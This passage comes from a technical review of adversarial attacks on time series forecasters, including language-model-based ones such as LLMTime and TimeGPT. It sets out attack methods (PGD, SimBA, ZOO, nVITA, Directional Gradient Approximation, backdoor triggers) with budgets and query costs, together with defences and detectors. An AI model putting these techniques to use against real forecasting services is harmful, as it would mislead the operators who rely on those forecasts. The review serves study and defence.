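where $d$ is the number of series and the $\gamma_i$ are learned weights. If it selects a series, it draws the changes from a normal distribution with learned mean and variance. The probabilities add up to at most $\kappa$, so the attack alters no more than $\kappa$ series on average, though a single draw can exceed that. With ten series, $\kappa = 3$ and equal weights, each series has a 30% chance of selection.

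The rule for selecting a series is a step function, so its gradient with respect to $\gamma_i$ is zero almost everywhere. The code must approximate this gradient to learn the weights, but it is unclear how. The printed algorithm also has no step that clips the random changes to the budget, and it is unclear whether the code does. If it doesn't, the learned attack could make larger changes than the deterministic one.

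### Scoring a forecast distribution

Liu and colleagues mainly attacked DeepVAR, a recurrent network that outputs a joint probability distribution for several series. To score it they use the weighted quantile loss (wQL). Let $q^{(\alpha)}$ be the forecast's $\alpha$-quantile, the value that the model expects the outcome to stay below with probability $\alpha$. For true values $y$,

$$\mathrm{wQL}(\alpha) = \frac{2\sum \big[\alpha \max(y - q^{(\alpha)}, 0) + (1-\alpha)\max(q^{(\alpha)} - y, 0)\big]}{\sum |y|},$$

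where the sums run over the series and steps being scored. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the absolute error of the median divided by the total size of the true values. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a quantile that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The reported figure averages the loss over $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.9$.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all quantiles. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$ and a true value $y$,

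$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(u) - \mathbf{1}\{u \ge y\}\big)^2\, du = \mathbb{E}|Y - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y - Y'|,$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $F$. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The averaged wQL approximates the CRPS divided by the average size of the true values, but it gives little weight to the tails beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles.

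Both scores depend on the width of the distribution, which an MAE computed from the median ignores. Suppose an attack leaves the median demand forecast at 100 but narrows a normal distribution around it:

| True demand | Absolute error of the median | CRPS, standard deviation 20 | CRPS, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 130 | 30 | 19.9 | 27.2 |

The attack makes the forecast overconfident. An operator who sets reserves from the upper quantiles would hold too little when demand reaches 130, but the MAE would not change. The CRPS improves when demand is 100, so averaging it over many windows could still hide the damage.

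Overconfidence also arises without an attacker when users supply predicted covariates as if they were known future values, as *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) documents.

### Results on DeepVAR

Liu and colleagues used versions of the Traffic and Electricity datasets, plus half-hourly New York taxi traffic and daily Wikipedia page views. Each DeepVAR model forecast ten series. The attacker tried to halve or double the clean forecast of one series at the last step of the horizon or, on Traffic, of two series at the last two steps. The paper reports whichever goal caused the larger error.

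The budget was half the largest absolute value in the window. As printed, this maximum covers all ten series, so the attacker could change a small customer's reading by many times its normal level. The table gives the average wQL by the number of series altered. On Traffic, two series are targets, which leaves only eight to alter, so the last column there means all eight.

| Dataset | Version | No attack | 1 series | 5 series | 9 series |
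|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deterministic | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.577 | 0.828 |
| Electricity | Learned | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.914 | 1.032 |
| Traffic | Deterministic | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.277 | 0.464 |
| Traffic | Learned | 0.228 | 0.243 | 0.272 | 0.408 |
| Taxi | Deterministic | 1.214 | 1.315 | 2.032 | 2.561 |
| Taxi | Learned | 1.212 | 1.460 | 1.912 | 2.482 |
| Wiki | Deterministic | 0.165 | 0.243 | 0.426 | 0.628 |
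| Wiki | Learned | 0.175 | 0.326 | 0.534 | 0.846 |

By altering five other series, the deterministic attack doubled the error on Electricity and the learned attack tripled it, so this model can clearly be attacked through other series. The evidence is weaker for very sparse attacks. On Traffic, altering one or three series with the deterministic method slightly lowered the error. On Electricity, altering one series added 0.056 to the error, less than the reported spread of 0.17 around the clean average. The experiments also lack a comparison with random changes of the same size, which is especially important because the attack budget is large.

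The learned version did more damage throughout on Electricity and Wiki, but the deterministic version did more on Traffic and Taxi when the attacker could alter five or more series. The Taxi scores also call for caution because the clean model's average wQL was 1.21, which is worse than the score of exactly 1 obtained by forecasting zero at every quantile for positive data.

Liu and colleagues tested on Electricity whether an attack on DeepVAR works just as well when the perturbation is computed on DeepAR, which forecasts each series from its own past. The algorithm had selected series 5 as the best one to perturb when attacking the forecast of series 1. When they computed the perturbation of series 5 on DeepAR and fed it to DeepVAR, the average wQL for series 1 rose from 0.288 to 0.322. A perturbation computed on DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

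Their conclusion that univariate attacks do not carry over to multivariate models is open to doubt, because DeepAR's forecast of series 5 contains no information about series 1, so its perturbation was aimed at a different outcome. Scores also vary between experiments. The main experiment gave 0.341 for altering one series, and the difference between that and 0.390 is larger than the whole effect of the univariate perturbation.

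### Randomised smoothing and adversarial training

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the resulting forecast distributions. Liu and colleagues prove that a perturbation $\delta$ can change the smoothed distribution function by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This guarantee is far too weak for the attacks they tested. Two distribution functions never differ by more than 1, and with ten series and $\sigma = 0.1$ the bound passes 1 once $\|\delta\|_2$ exceeds about 0.03. The experiments also scaled the noise to each reading, whereas the theorem assumes the same noise level everywhere.

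Their adversarial training, which they call mini-max defence, alternates between training the learned attack to increase the forecast error and training the forecaster to assign high probability to the true future despite the attack. The defender doesn't know which series attackers will target or how many they will alter, so the training attack alters about five.

The table compares both defences with data augmentation, which trains the model on noisy inputs. The attacker alters nine series, or all eight available in the Traffic dataset. Informer forecasts single values rather than distributions, so its row gives the MSE.

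| Model, data and attack | No defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVAR, Traffic, deterministic | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| DeepVAR, Wiki, deterministic | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |
| DeepVAR, Electricity, deterministic | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| DeepVAR, Electricity, learned | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
| Informer, Traffic, deterministic | 1.314 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 2.182 |

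Smoothing adds little here over augmentation, which is the fair comparison because smoothing's base model also trains on noisy inputs. Adversarial training removed almost all of the attack's effect on Traffic, where the defended model's error on clean inputs was 0.184. On Electricity it helped much less against the deterministic attack, and with Informer it made the attacked forecasts considerably worse.

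Whether adversarial training appears to help can also depend on the metric. Under the deterministic attack on Electricity, it lowered the wQL from 0.828 to 0.750 but raised the mean absolute percentage error from 101% to 125%. The percentage error uses only the average forecast and divides each error by the true value, so errors on small true values count heavily. The opposite changes may therefore reflect how the metrics weight errors as well as the width of the forecast distribution, which only the wQL takes into account.

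### Cross-variable attacks since 2023

The experiments on DeepVAR and Informer are now mainly of historical interest, and their numbers don't apply to models such as Chronos-2. Recent work has moved to more specific settings. nVITA is also an indirect and sparse attack.

In road networks, each variable is a sensor, and the forecaster passes information between neighbouring sensors. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, distinguishes the sensors the attacker can read, those they can alter and those whose forecasts they want to change. If the last two sets don't overlap, the attacker can change the target forecasts only indirectly, through information passed from other sensors, as in Liu and colleagues' formulation.

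Zhang computes the error only on the target sensors, because an average over the network can hide a local attack. If an attack on five of 200 sensors raises their MAE from 3 to 9 mph, the network-wide MAE rises only from 3 to 3.15 mph. The paper's main attack imitates a traffic jam by pushing the forecast toward low speeds while penalising readings that disagree with neighbouring sensors or change abruptly. It increased the error on the target roads several-fold and barely changed the network average. But by default it alters readings from the target roads as well as their neighbours, so this result doesn't show how much an indirect attack can achieve.

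Backdoor research suggests that attacking a series directly is usually more effective than attacking it through others. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) spreads a trigger over variables related to the target, since a strange forecast would lead people to inspect the target's own inputs first. Choosing these variables at random weakened the attack more than any other change to its design. But the variables it selects usually include the target itself, because the target's own past influences its forecast most.

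The correlations that make these attacks possible can also help detect them. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* reports that a regression on the other variables explains a median of 93% to 98% of each variable's variance on traffic and electricity data. The paper uses this to repair poisoned training data, but a defender could run a similar check on inputs at forecast time. If an attacker altered only one series, it would no longer match the values predicted from the others. The check would be much less useful if the attacker altered nine of ten series, because little unaltered data would remain for comparison.

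Zhang's defence applies this idea to roads. A detector marks sensors whose readings are inconsistent with those of their neighbours, and the forecaster receives the detector's output as an extra input. The defence beat adversarial training in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset against attackers who knew about the detector.

### Gradients through sampled futures

Gradient attacks are harder to apply when the model forecasts a distribution. DeepAR predicts the mean and standard deviation of the next value, draws a value from that distribution, and feeds it back as input to predict the one after. Each run produces one possible future, and many runs approximate the forecast distribution. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attack the average of some statistic $\chi$ over these futures, such as the demand at a given hour. They need the gradient of that average with respect to the perturbation, but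 it has no closed form, and changing the input also changes which futures the model draws.

They compare two estimates. The score-function method raises or lowers the probability of each sampled future $y^l$ according to its value of $\chi$. With $M$ samples and forecast density $p$,

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}[\chi(y)] \approx \frac1M \sum_{l=1}^{M} \chi(y^l)\, \nabla_\delta \log p(y^l \mid x+\delta).$$

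Reparametrisation draws the random numbers before running the model. Each value becomes

$$y_i = \mu_i + \xi_i\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is a standard normal draw that does not depend on the input, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the network's outputs. With the draws fixed, the whole future is an ordinary differentiable function of the perturbation. The attacker computes its gradient by backpropagation and averages over samples.

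To see why the choice of estimator matters, suppose a one-step forecast is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and raising the input raises the mean by the same amount, so the true gradient is 1. Every reparametrised sample gives exactly 1. The score-function samples average 1 but have a standard deviation of about 10. With the 50 samples that Dang-Nhu and colleagues used, the score-function estimate has a standard error of 1.4 and may have the wrong sign. Subtracting the mean from $\chi$ first, a standard correction that their printed formula omits, would reduce this error to 0.2, so their comparison may understate how well the score-function method can perform.

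One advantage of the score-function method is that it needs no derivative of $\chi$, so it can attack a yes-or-no statistic, such as whether a share price will cross a limit. The gradient of such a statistic through each sampled future is zero almost everywhere.

### Electricity and stock forecasts

In the electricity experiment, DeepAR read 168 hourly values and forecast the next 24. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked the average forecast for the 18th hour, with targets 50% above and 50% below its clean value. At a budget of 0.8, the reparametrised attack raised the forecast by a median of about 15% or lowered it by about 20%, so the forecast typically moved less than halfway to the target. In the underestimation examples, the forecast stays close to the clean one for the first hours and falls below it later, as expected when the objective includes only one hour.

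For the stock experiments, they trained their own probabilistic LSTM on S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000, with 241 daily prices as input and the next ten as output. They measured the perturbation by the L2 norm of the relative price changes. A budget of 0.1 allows one price to change by 10%, or all 241 to change by about 0.6% each.

One attack was designed to turn a buy recommendation into a sell recommendation, or the reverse. At a budget of 0.1, reparametrisation succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function method. In a variant where the forecast was also conditioned on a given future price, it succeeded about 80% of the time.

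A second attack was meant to reverse the ranking of shares by expected return. The trading strategy buys the shares with the highest forecasts and sells those with the lowest, and a budget of only 0.016 was enough to make it lose money. But setting the attack's target requires the true future returns, and an attacker who knew those could profit more easily by trading on them.

These experiments target averages of the forecast distribution, as do those of Liu and colleagues. Neither paper tries to make the distribution narrower, so neither tests the overconfidence attack sketched above. Dang-Nhu and colleagues did score the unattacked stock forecasts as distributions, using a discretised score related to the CRPS because the continuous version took too much memory.

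### Weather ensembles

GenCast also samples its forecasts, but each one takes 40 denoising steps, which makes backpropagation through all 40 impractical. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck replace them with two steps, one at high noise and one at low noise, and draw new noise levels at each of the attack's 50 iterations. Using the single-step approximation from GenCast's training instead reduced the attack's effect to 59% for wind and 34% for rain.

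The attack alters weather variables across the globe to change the forecast of one variable at one place two days later. The added noise is at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the weather. At this limit, the attack raised forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 m/s, temperature by 24.6 °C or 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm across 100 populated places.

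These figures come from the median of five forecasts, so they show that the centre of the ensemble moved but give little information about its spread. The effect was also hard to confine. When the attack removed the eastern part of the 2006 European heat wave from the forecast, the extreme temperatures disappeared from neighbouring regions too, and the forecast temperature around the North Sea fell to an implausible 5 to 10 °C.

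## Attacks without gradients, on pretrained and language-model forecasters

A customer of a commercial forecasting service sees only inputs and forecasts, so an attacker in that position cannot run FGSM or PGD on the model directly, because both need its gradients. The attacker could compute a perturbation on another model and transfer it, but under consistent perturbations the best transfer attack of Su and colleagues raised the average MSE by only 2% to 8%. The other option is to query the service repeatedly. Each reply contains the whole forecast, so the attacker can calculate its exact distance from the clean forecast or from a target. The reply does not include the gradient, which would show how that distance changes with each input.

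Queries cost money and can attract attention. TimeGPT is a pretrained forecaster that its owner offers only as an online service, and *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* reports paying $99 a month for 10,000 calls to it, or about one cent per forecast.

### Estimating the gradient from forecasts

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which comes from research on image classifiers, nudges one input at a time and measures the effect on the loss:

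$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \mu u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}.$$

Here $u_i$ has a 1 at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu$ is a small number. Suppose the attacker in the earlier linear example wants to raise both forecast steps by 0.1. Raising the first input by 0.01 reduces the MSE to the target from 0.0100 to 0.00893, and lowering it by 0.01 increases the MSE to 0.01113. The estimate is $-0.11$, which equals the exact gradient.

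Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per input value, or 256 for a window of 128 values. Zhang and colleagues limited ZOO to 500 queries, fewer than two complete estimates need. They also describe a version that uses fewer queries by comparing each raised input with the unchanged window, and 500 queries would allow three of those estimates. At 0.05 per step, three steps move a value by at most 0.15, while their comparison of attacks allowed 0.5 on data with unit variance. ZOO was the weakest method they tried, but that may be because it ran out of queries.

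The choice of reference matters here too. If the attacker wants to move away from the clean forecast, a linear model gives the same loss whether an input is nudged up or down, so the first two-sided gradient estimate is zero. A one-sided estimate needs fewer queries because it only nudges inputs up, but any nudge that affects the forecast increases the loss. Every estimate is therefore positive, and the first step raises the whole window.

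Natural evolution strategies estimate the gradient by changing all inputs at once. The attacker adds many random patterns to the window and averages the patterns, weighting each by the loss it produces. The number of queries doesn't have to grow with the window, but the estimate is noisy. *TSFAdv* uses this method in its 200-query search.

### Keeping the steps that help

The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) picks a direction at random, without estimating a gradient, and takes a step of fixed size along it. It keeps the step if the loss improves. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it leaves the input unchanged. It never uses the same direction twice.

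In the linear example, SimBA queries the clean forecast once and then reaches the target in three accepted steps, each changing a single input by 0.1. If it goes through the inputs in order and tries the upward step first, the MSE falls from 0.0100 to 0.00205, then to 0.00025 and then to zero. With 128 input values, one pass takes between 128 and 256 queries.

Besides directions that change a single input, Zhang and colleagues tried low-frequency cosine waves and wavelets, which are short patterns such as a block of raised values next to a block of lowered ones. Wavelets worked best, followed by single inputs and then cosine waves. Averaging within the forecaster could explain at most part of this ranking. A forecaster that averages neighbouring values should respond more when they move together, which would favour slow cosine waves as well as wavelets.

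### Searching for a single value, and learning to imitate the search

nVITA, the attack from *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting*, changes only $n$ values and has to find out which. It describes each change by three numbers: the time step, the variable and the size of the change. Differential evolution then searches over these numbers. It starts with a population of random candidates, combines them into new ones and keeps a new candidate if it scores better than the old one.

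Xiao and colleagues ran nVITA with $n = 1$, a population of 15 and 60 rounds, or about 900 queries per window. Some software multiplies the population size by the number of parameters searched, which would bring the total to about 2,700. For a non-targeted attack with $n = 1$, exhaustive search may take fewer queries. If the model is close to linear, the best change is the largest one allowed, so the attacker need only test the upper and lower limits for each value. A window of 24 steps and three variables would take 144 queries.

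To avoid querying the victim model for each new window, Xiao and colleagues collected 100 nVITA attacks and trained a small convolutional network to imitate them. The network outputs a sensitivity score and a perturbation for each time step, and the attacker applies the perturbation only at the highest-scoring step. Collecting the 100 examples still takes about 90,000 queries, so the method saves queries only for someone who plans well over 100 attacks.

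| Attack | Queries per window | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, as tested | up to 500 | up to $5 |
| SimBA, one pass over 128 values | 128 to 256 | $1.28 to $2.56 |
| nVITA, one altered value | about 900 | about $9 |
| Learned imitation of nVITA | none after training | about $900 once |

The learned attack, which imitates nVITA, is much weaker than nVITA at the largest budget, 0.2 times the average range of the data. On German electricity data, nVITA raised a GRU's root relative squared error from 0.541 to 0.883, and the learned attack raised it to 0.620. A forecaster that always predicts the mean has an error of 1. Across three networks and two datasets (electricity and New Zealand temperatures), the learned attack's increase in error was between 19% and 46% of nVITA's. Xiao and colleagues call the performance comparable. Multiplying the learned perturbation by 1.75 narrows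 the gap, but also makes the perturbation larger than those the network learned from nVITA.

At a quarter of that budget, the learned attack beat nVITA on the temperature data for two of the three networks. Either nVITA's evolutionary search had stopped too early or the learned attack's perturbations exceeded the limit. On exchange rates and oil prices, neither attack had much effect, and the learned attack picked the same time step as nVITA in at most 20% of cases. Xiao and colleagues don't compare the learned attack with changing a random time step by the same amount, which would show whether it had learned where to attack.

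### Six pretrained forecasters under attack

Zhang and colleagues applied non-targeted attacks to six pretrained forecasters without changing their weights. TimesFM, TimeMoE and Chronos predict the future piece by piece and feed each piece back as input, as language models do. UniTS, Moirai and TabPFN-TS predict all steps at once. The eight datasets cover road traffic, cloud computing, electricity, electrical transformers, sales, weather, solar power and US births. Each model took 128 past values of a single series as input and usually predicted the next 48.

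The table gives their relative error score, which here is the increase in error divided by the clean error. The averages cover all eight datasets. As in the targeted tests, there are no PGD results for Chronos or TabPFN-TS.

| Model | PGD, Electricity | PGD, Solar | PGD, US Births | PGD, average | SimBA, Electricity | SimBA, Solar | SimBA, US Births | SimBA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
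| TimesFM | 27.25 | 48.79 | 30.28 | 33.05 | 1.45 | 3.03 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.43 | 1.60 | 0.77 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Chronos | – | – | – | – | 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | – | – | – | 0.53 | 1.64 | 2.50 | 1.35 |

TimesFM is by far the most vulnerable model under PGD. Its clean error on Solar is 0.36 times the average true value, so a score of 48.79 corresponds to an error of about 18 times that average. No solar plant could produce the output in such a forecast, and an operator would notice. SimBA's score of 3.03 corresponds to an error of about 1.5 times the average, which still makes the forecast useless.

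These perturbations are fairly large. The scores average over budgets of 0.25 to 1 times the window's variance, applied to between a quarter and all of the time steps. With unit variance, the largest budget lets every reading move by a full standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues compare PGD, SimBA and ZOO with one another but not with random noise, so it is unclear how much of SimBA's smaller effects random noise of the same size would also produce.

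They suggest that accurate models tend to be more vulnerable, with TimesFM as the main example. UniTS and TabPFN-TS don't fit this pattern. UniTS has low attack scores, although its clean errors are close to those of TimesFM on most datasets. TabPFN-TS has the largest average clean error of the six models but the second-highest scores under SimBA.

### Robust models or obstructed gradients

SimBA raised TimeMoE's error by 77% on average, compared with 31% for PGD, and did more damage on each of the eight datasets, although it had the same budgets and much less information. PGD's smaller effect therefore doesn't show that TimeMoE is robust, because PGD failed to find more harmful perturbations within the budget. Researchers who test image classifiers treat this pattern as a warning that the gradients are misleading.

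Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's gating mechanism makes gradients less useful for attacking it. The model sends each piece of the input to a few of its many expert subnetworks. A small change can switch a piece to a different expert, but the gradient reflects only the experts currently in use. SimBA compares actual forecasts, so it detects the effect of the switch. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolates the gating.

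A badly chosen step size can also make PGD look weak. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that, on a different type of forecaster, attacks without gradients caused at least 33% more MAE than PGD with a small step size. Running PGD on TimeMoE with several step sizes, and with gradients averaged over slightly different inputs, would help distinguish between the two causes. Either way, TimeMoE's average score under SimBA is higher than that of Moirai, Chronos or UniTS, so it is not especially robust.

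The evidence that UniTS is robust is stronger, since both attacks had little effect on it. Zhang and colleagues credit its training on several tasks, but this is a guess because the six models differ in many ways. Attacks with other objectives do change its forecasts. In the targeted tests, PGD closed 45% of the distance to a flipped forecast, which means moving the forecast by at least 0.89 times its average absolute value.

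### Window length, model size and the latest inputs

Zhang and colleagues found that longer windows amplify attacks, but this is hard to interpret because the attacker could also change more values. Short forecasts usually had higher relative scores than long ones, perhaps because long forecasts have larger clean errors. The effect of the horizon is also hard to isolate, because the longer horizons were tested with 256-step windows, so horizon and window length changed together.

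Larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but TimesFM's 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version. Size had no consistent effect under SimBA. One possible explanation is that larger models have more exploitable directions, which attacks can find only with gradients. Another is that larger models forecast more accurately, so the same absolute damage produces a higher relative score.

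Forecasts are usually most sensitive to the latest inputs, so an attacker can save many queries by estimating the gradient only for those. Estimating it for the last 32 of 128 values takes 64 queries instead of 256.

### Directional Gradient Approximation

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, which Fuqiang Liu, Jiang and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, attacks forecasters built on language models, including LLMTime and Time-LLM. LLMTime writes the past values as text and uses a general language model to continue the sequence. Time-LLM keeps a language model fixed and trains a layer that converts time series into a form the model can use. The paper also attacks TimeGPT, which its developers trained on time series from the start.

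The attack, called Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), starts from the non-targeted problem. The attacker doesn't know the true future, so the clean forecast takes its place. Liu, Jiang and colleagues then replace this problem with a targeted one, in which the forecast should move toward white noise. They draw each value of the target $y'$ independently from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the input. The attacker adds a small random signal $\theta$ to the window and compares the two losses:

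$$c = \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\theta), y'\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y'\big), \qquad g_i = \frac{c}{\theta_i}, \qquad \delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This takes only two queries but gets very little information from them. Every entry of $g$ has the same numerator, so the model's outputs determine only whether the signs of $g$ all match those of the random $\theta$ or are all reversed.

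In the linear example with a target 0.1 above the clean forecast, suppose $\theta = (0.01, -0.01, 0.01)$. This perturbation lowers the loss, so the attacker should continue in the same direction, and with a budget of 0.1 both outputs rise by 0.04. FGSM would have raised all three inputs and hit the target exactly. The printed formula, presumably because of a misprint, adds the sign of the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would lower both outputs by 0.04, away from the target.

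A long window makes the weakness more serious, because the changes in a random pattern mostly cancel, as they do with random noise. Language models also usually sample their output, so two queries with the same input can give different forecasts. The code may average over several random signals, which would help with both problems but take more queries.

The target is useful because, if the reference were the clean forecast, any $\theta$ that affected the output would increase the loss, and the attacker would learn nothing from the comparison.

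DGA is not a targeted attack in the strict sense, because the attacker does not want the forecast to match the particular random sequence used as the target. Averaged over many draws of white noise with mean $m$, the squared distance from the forecast to the target equals its squared distance to a flat line at $m$ plus a constant. The attack therefore pulls the forecast, on average, toward the mean of the window. Liu, Jiang and colleagues measure success by the error to the true future, as for a non-targeted attack. They also describe the attacked forecasts as resembling a random walk. Unlike white noise, a random walk adds up random steps, so its neighbouring values are closely related.

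### DGA compared with random noise

The experiments used five datasets, with windows of 96 steps, a horizon of 48 and a perturbation of 2% of each dataset's mean. The baseline was random noise of the same intensity. The table gives the MAE on Istanbul road traffic and on exchange rates, along with the average percentage increase over all five datasets, which is calculated from the published figures.

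| Model | Traffic: clean | Noise | DGA | Exchange: clean | Noise | DGA | Average rise, noise | Average rise, DGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime, GPT-3.5 | 0.844 | 0.908 | 1.073 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.224 | 6% | 26% |
| LLMTime, GPT-4 | 0.779 | 0.864 | 1.214 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 11% | 30% |
| LLMTime, LLaMa 2 | 1.005 | 1.063 | 1.083 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.213 | 6% | 12% |
| LLMTime, Mistral | 0.973 | 1.031 | 1.217 | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.303 | 8% | 13% |
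| Time-LLM, GPT-2 | 1.013 | 1.221 | 1.328 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.256 | 7% | 33% |
| TimeGPT | 1.201 | 1.204 | 1.218 | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.556 | 3% | 25% |
| iTransformer | 0.995 | 1.015 | 1.034 | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.178 | 6% | 10% |
| TimesNet | 1.022 | 1.035 | 1.047 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.194 | 1% | 4% |

DGA produced a higher MAE than noise in 37 of 40 comparisons and a higher MSE in 34, so its effect goes beyond that of simply disturbing the input. The size of this advantage is hard to judge without the spread over repeated runs, especially for models that sample. TimeGPT's MAE rose by 1% to 5% on three datasets and by more than 50% on Weather and Exchange, a sharp difference that its average hides.

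A budget of 2% of the mean may explain part of this. Exchange rates often change little over a few months compared with their level, so 2% can be a large share of the variation the model has to forecast. On a series that swings widely around a low mean, the same rule allows only a very small perturbation relative to the swings.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet. The averages support this, but LLaMa 2 at 12% and Mistral at 13% are close to iTransformer at 10%. The comparison also covers only one weak attack. An attacker with gradients could harm iTransformer's forecasts more, and its parameters are easy to obtain or reproduce.

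### The energy-forecasting replication

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, by Ma, Sun and colleagues, repeated DGA in December 2025 on TimeGPT, TimeLLM (listed as Time-LLM in the previous table) and a newer TimesFM with 500 million parameters. The data are transformer oil temperature (ETTh2), energy consumption in northern Illinois and electricity consumption in Romania. The study reports MAE, MSE and $R^2$, which is 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the true values, so a perfect forecast scores 100% and always predicting the mean scores 0%.

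| Model | Data | MAE clean | MAE attacked | MSE clean | MSE attacked | $R^2$ clean | $R^2$ attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | ETTh2 | 0.269 | 0.345 | 0.128 | 0.203 | 87.1% | 79.6% |
| TimeGPT | Illinois | 0.282 | 0.448 | 0.196 | 0.351 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| TimeGPT | Romania | 0.154 | 0.423 | 0.050 | 0.284 | 93.6% | 63.4% |
| TimeLLM | ETTh2 | 0.257 | 0.368 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 82.7% | 66.9% |
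| TimeLLM | Illinois | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 71.0% | 62.7% |
| TimeLLM | Romania | 0.403 | 0.534 | 0.293 | 0.477 | 69.4% | 50.3% |
| TimesFM | ETTh2 | 0.245 | 0.324 | 0.118 | 0.181 | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| TimesFM | Illinois | 0.257 | 0.425 | 0.182 | 0.330 | 77.4% | 59.0% |
| TimesFM | Romania | 0.208 | 0.397 | 0.107 | 0.269 | 88.3% | 70.5% |

The error rose in all nine cases, and TimeGPT's MAE on the Romanian data nearly tripled. However, the forecasts remained far from the attack's nominal target of white noise, which would have an $R^2$ of about $-100\%$ if it had the same mean and variance as the true values. The attacked forecasts had an $R^2$ of 50% to 83%.

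These figures are not a clean estimate of how well DGA works in general, because the study's main purpose was to test a detector, and Ma, Sun and colleagues made sure that the attacks succeeded before testing the detector on them. Their perturbation scale of 0.2 is ten times the original budget, if it is a share of the mean. They also give no results for random noise.

On TimesFM and the Illinois data, they compared DGA with white-box attacks whose target was a forecast of zero at every step. FGSM therefore didn't need the true future values. The clean MAE was 0.257. DGA raised it to 0.425, FGSM to 0.534, BIM to 0.651 and PGD to 0.665, so DGA's increase was about 41% of PGD's. When DGA changed only 40% of the time steps, the MAE still rose to 0.403.

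PGD did far less damage here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests on TimesFM, where it multiplied the error many times over. The model version and the budget differ, and so does the objective. If the data are standardised, the target forecast of zero is close to the mean, and matching it exactly would give an $R^2$ of about zero or slightly below. PGD lowered the $R^2$ to 16.1%, which is close to the most damage possible with this target, whereas a non-targeted attack has no such limit.

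The detector splits each window into shorter series, for example the odd and the even time steps, and checks whether their forecasts agree. In the main tests it missed at most 8.7% of attacked windows and wrongly rejected at most 7.2% of clean ones. It measures agreement between the forecasts by correlation, which ignores their level, so a constant shift of the whole window should pass unnoticed. The study doesn't test an attacker who exploits this.

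### Newer pretrained forecasters

The models in these experiments now have successors with different designs. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes two of them. Chronos-Bolt predicts quantiles directly in a single pass and runs up to 250 times faster than the original Chronos. Moirai 2.0 divides the series into patches of one size instead of the several sizes used by the first Moirai.

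Published attacks on these newer models are hard to find. *TSFAdv* is recent but covers long-term forecasters in general. In *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing* (2026), a master's project, Achar attacked a pretrained forecaster with PGD, FGSM and BIM, then repaired it by editing a single layer. The edit reduced the MSE under PGD by a factor of 96 to 860 on four electricity series. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (November 2026) used TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM to study defences for energy forecasting.

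The older models' scores are a poor guide to their successors' robustness. Zhang and colleagues did not apply PGD to Chronos because it outputs categories, but Chronos-Bolt outputs numerical quantiles, which removes that obstacle on the output side. If its inputs are also continuous, an attacker with the weights could apply PGD directly, and an attacker without the weights could run many more queries on a local copy in the same time.

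## Comparing attacks with MAE, MSE and relative measures

Researchers usually score both kinds of attack with MAE and MSE. A stronger non-targeted attack produces forecasts with a higher error against the true future, while a stronger targeted attack produces forecasts with a lower error against the target. Feng and colleagues tested Fre-CW in both settings on PatchTST with the ETTh2 dataset. It raised the MAE against the true future from 0.336 to 0.552 in the non-targeted test and lowered the MAE against the target from 0.357 to 0.250 in the targeted test.

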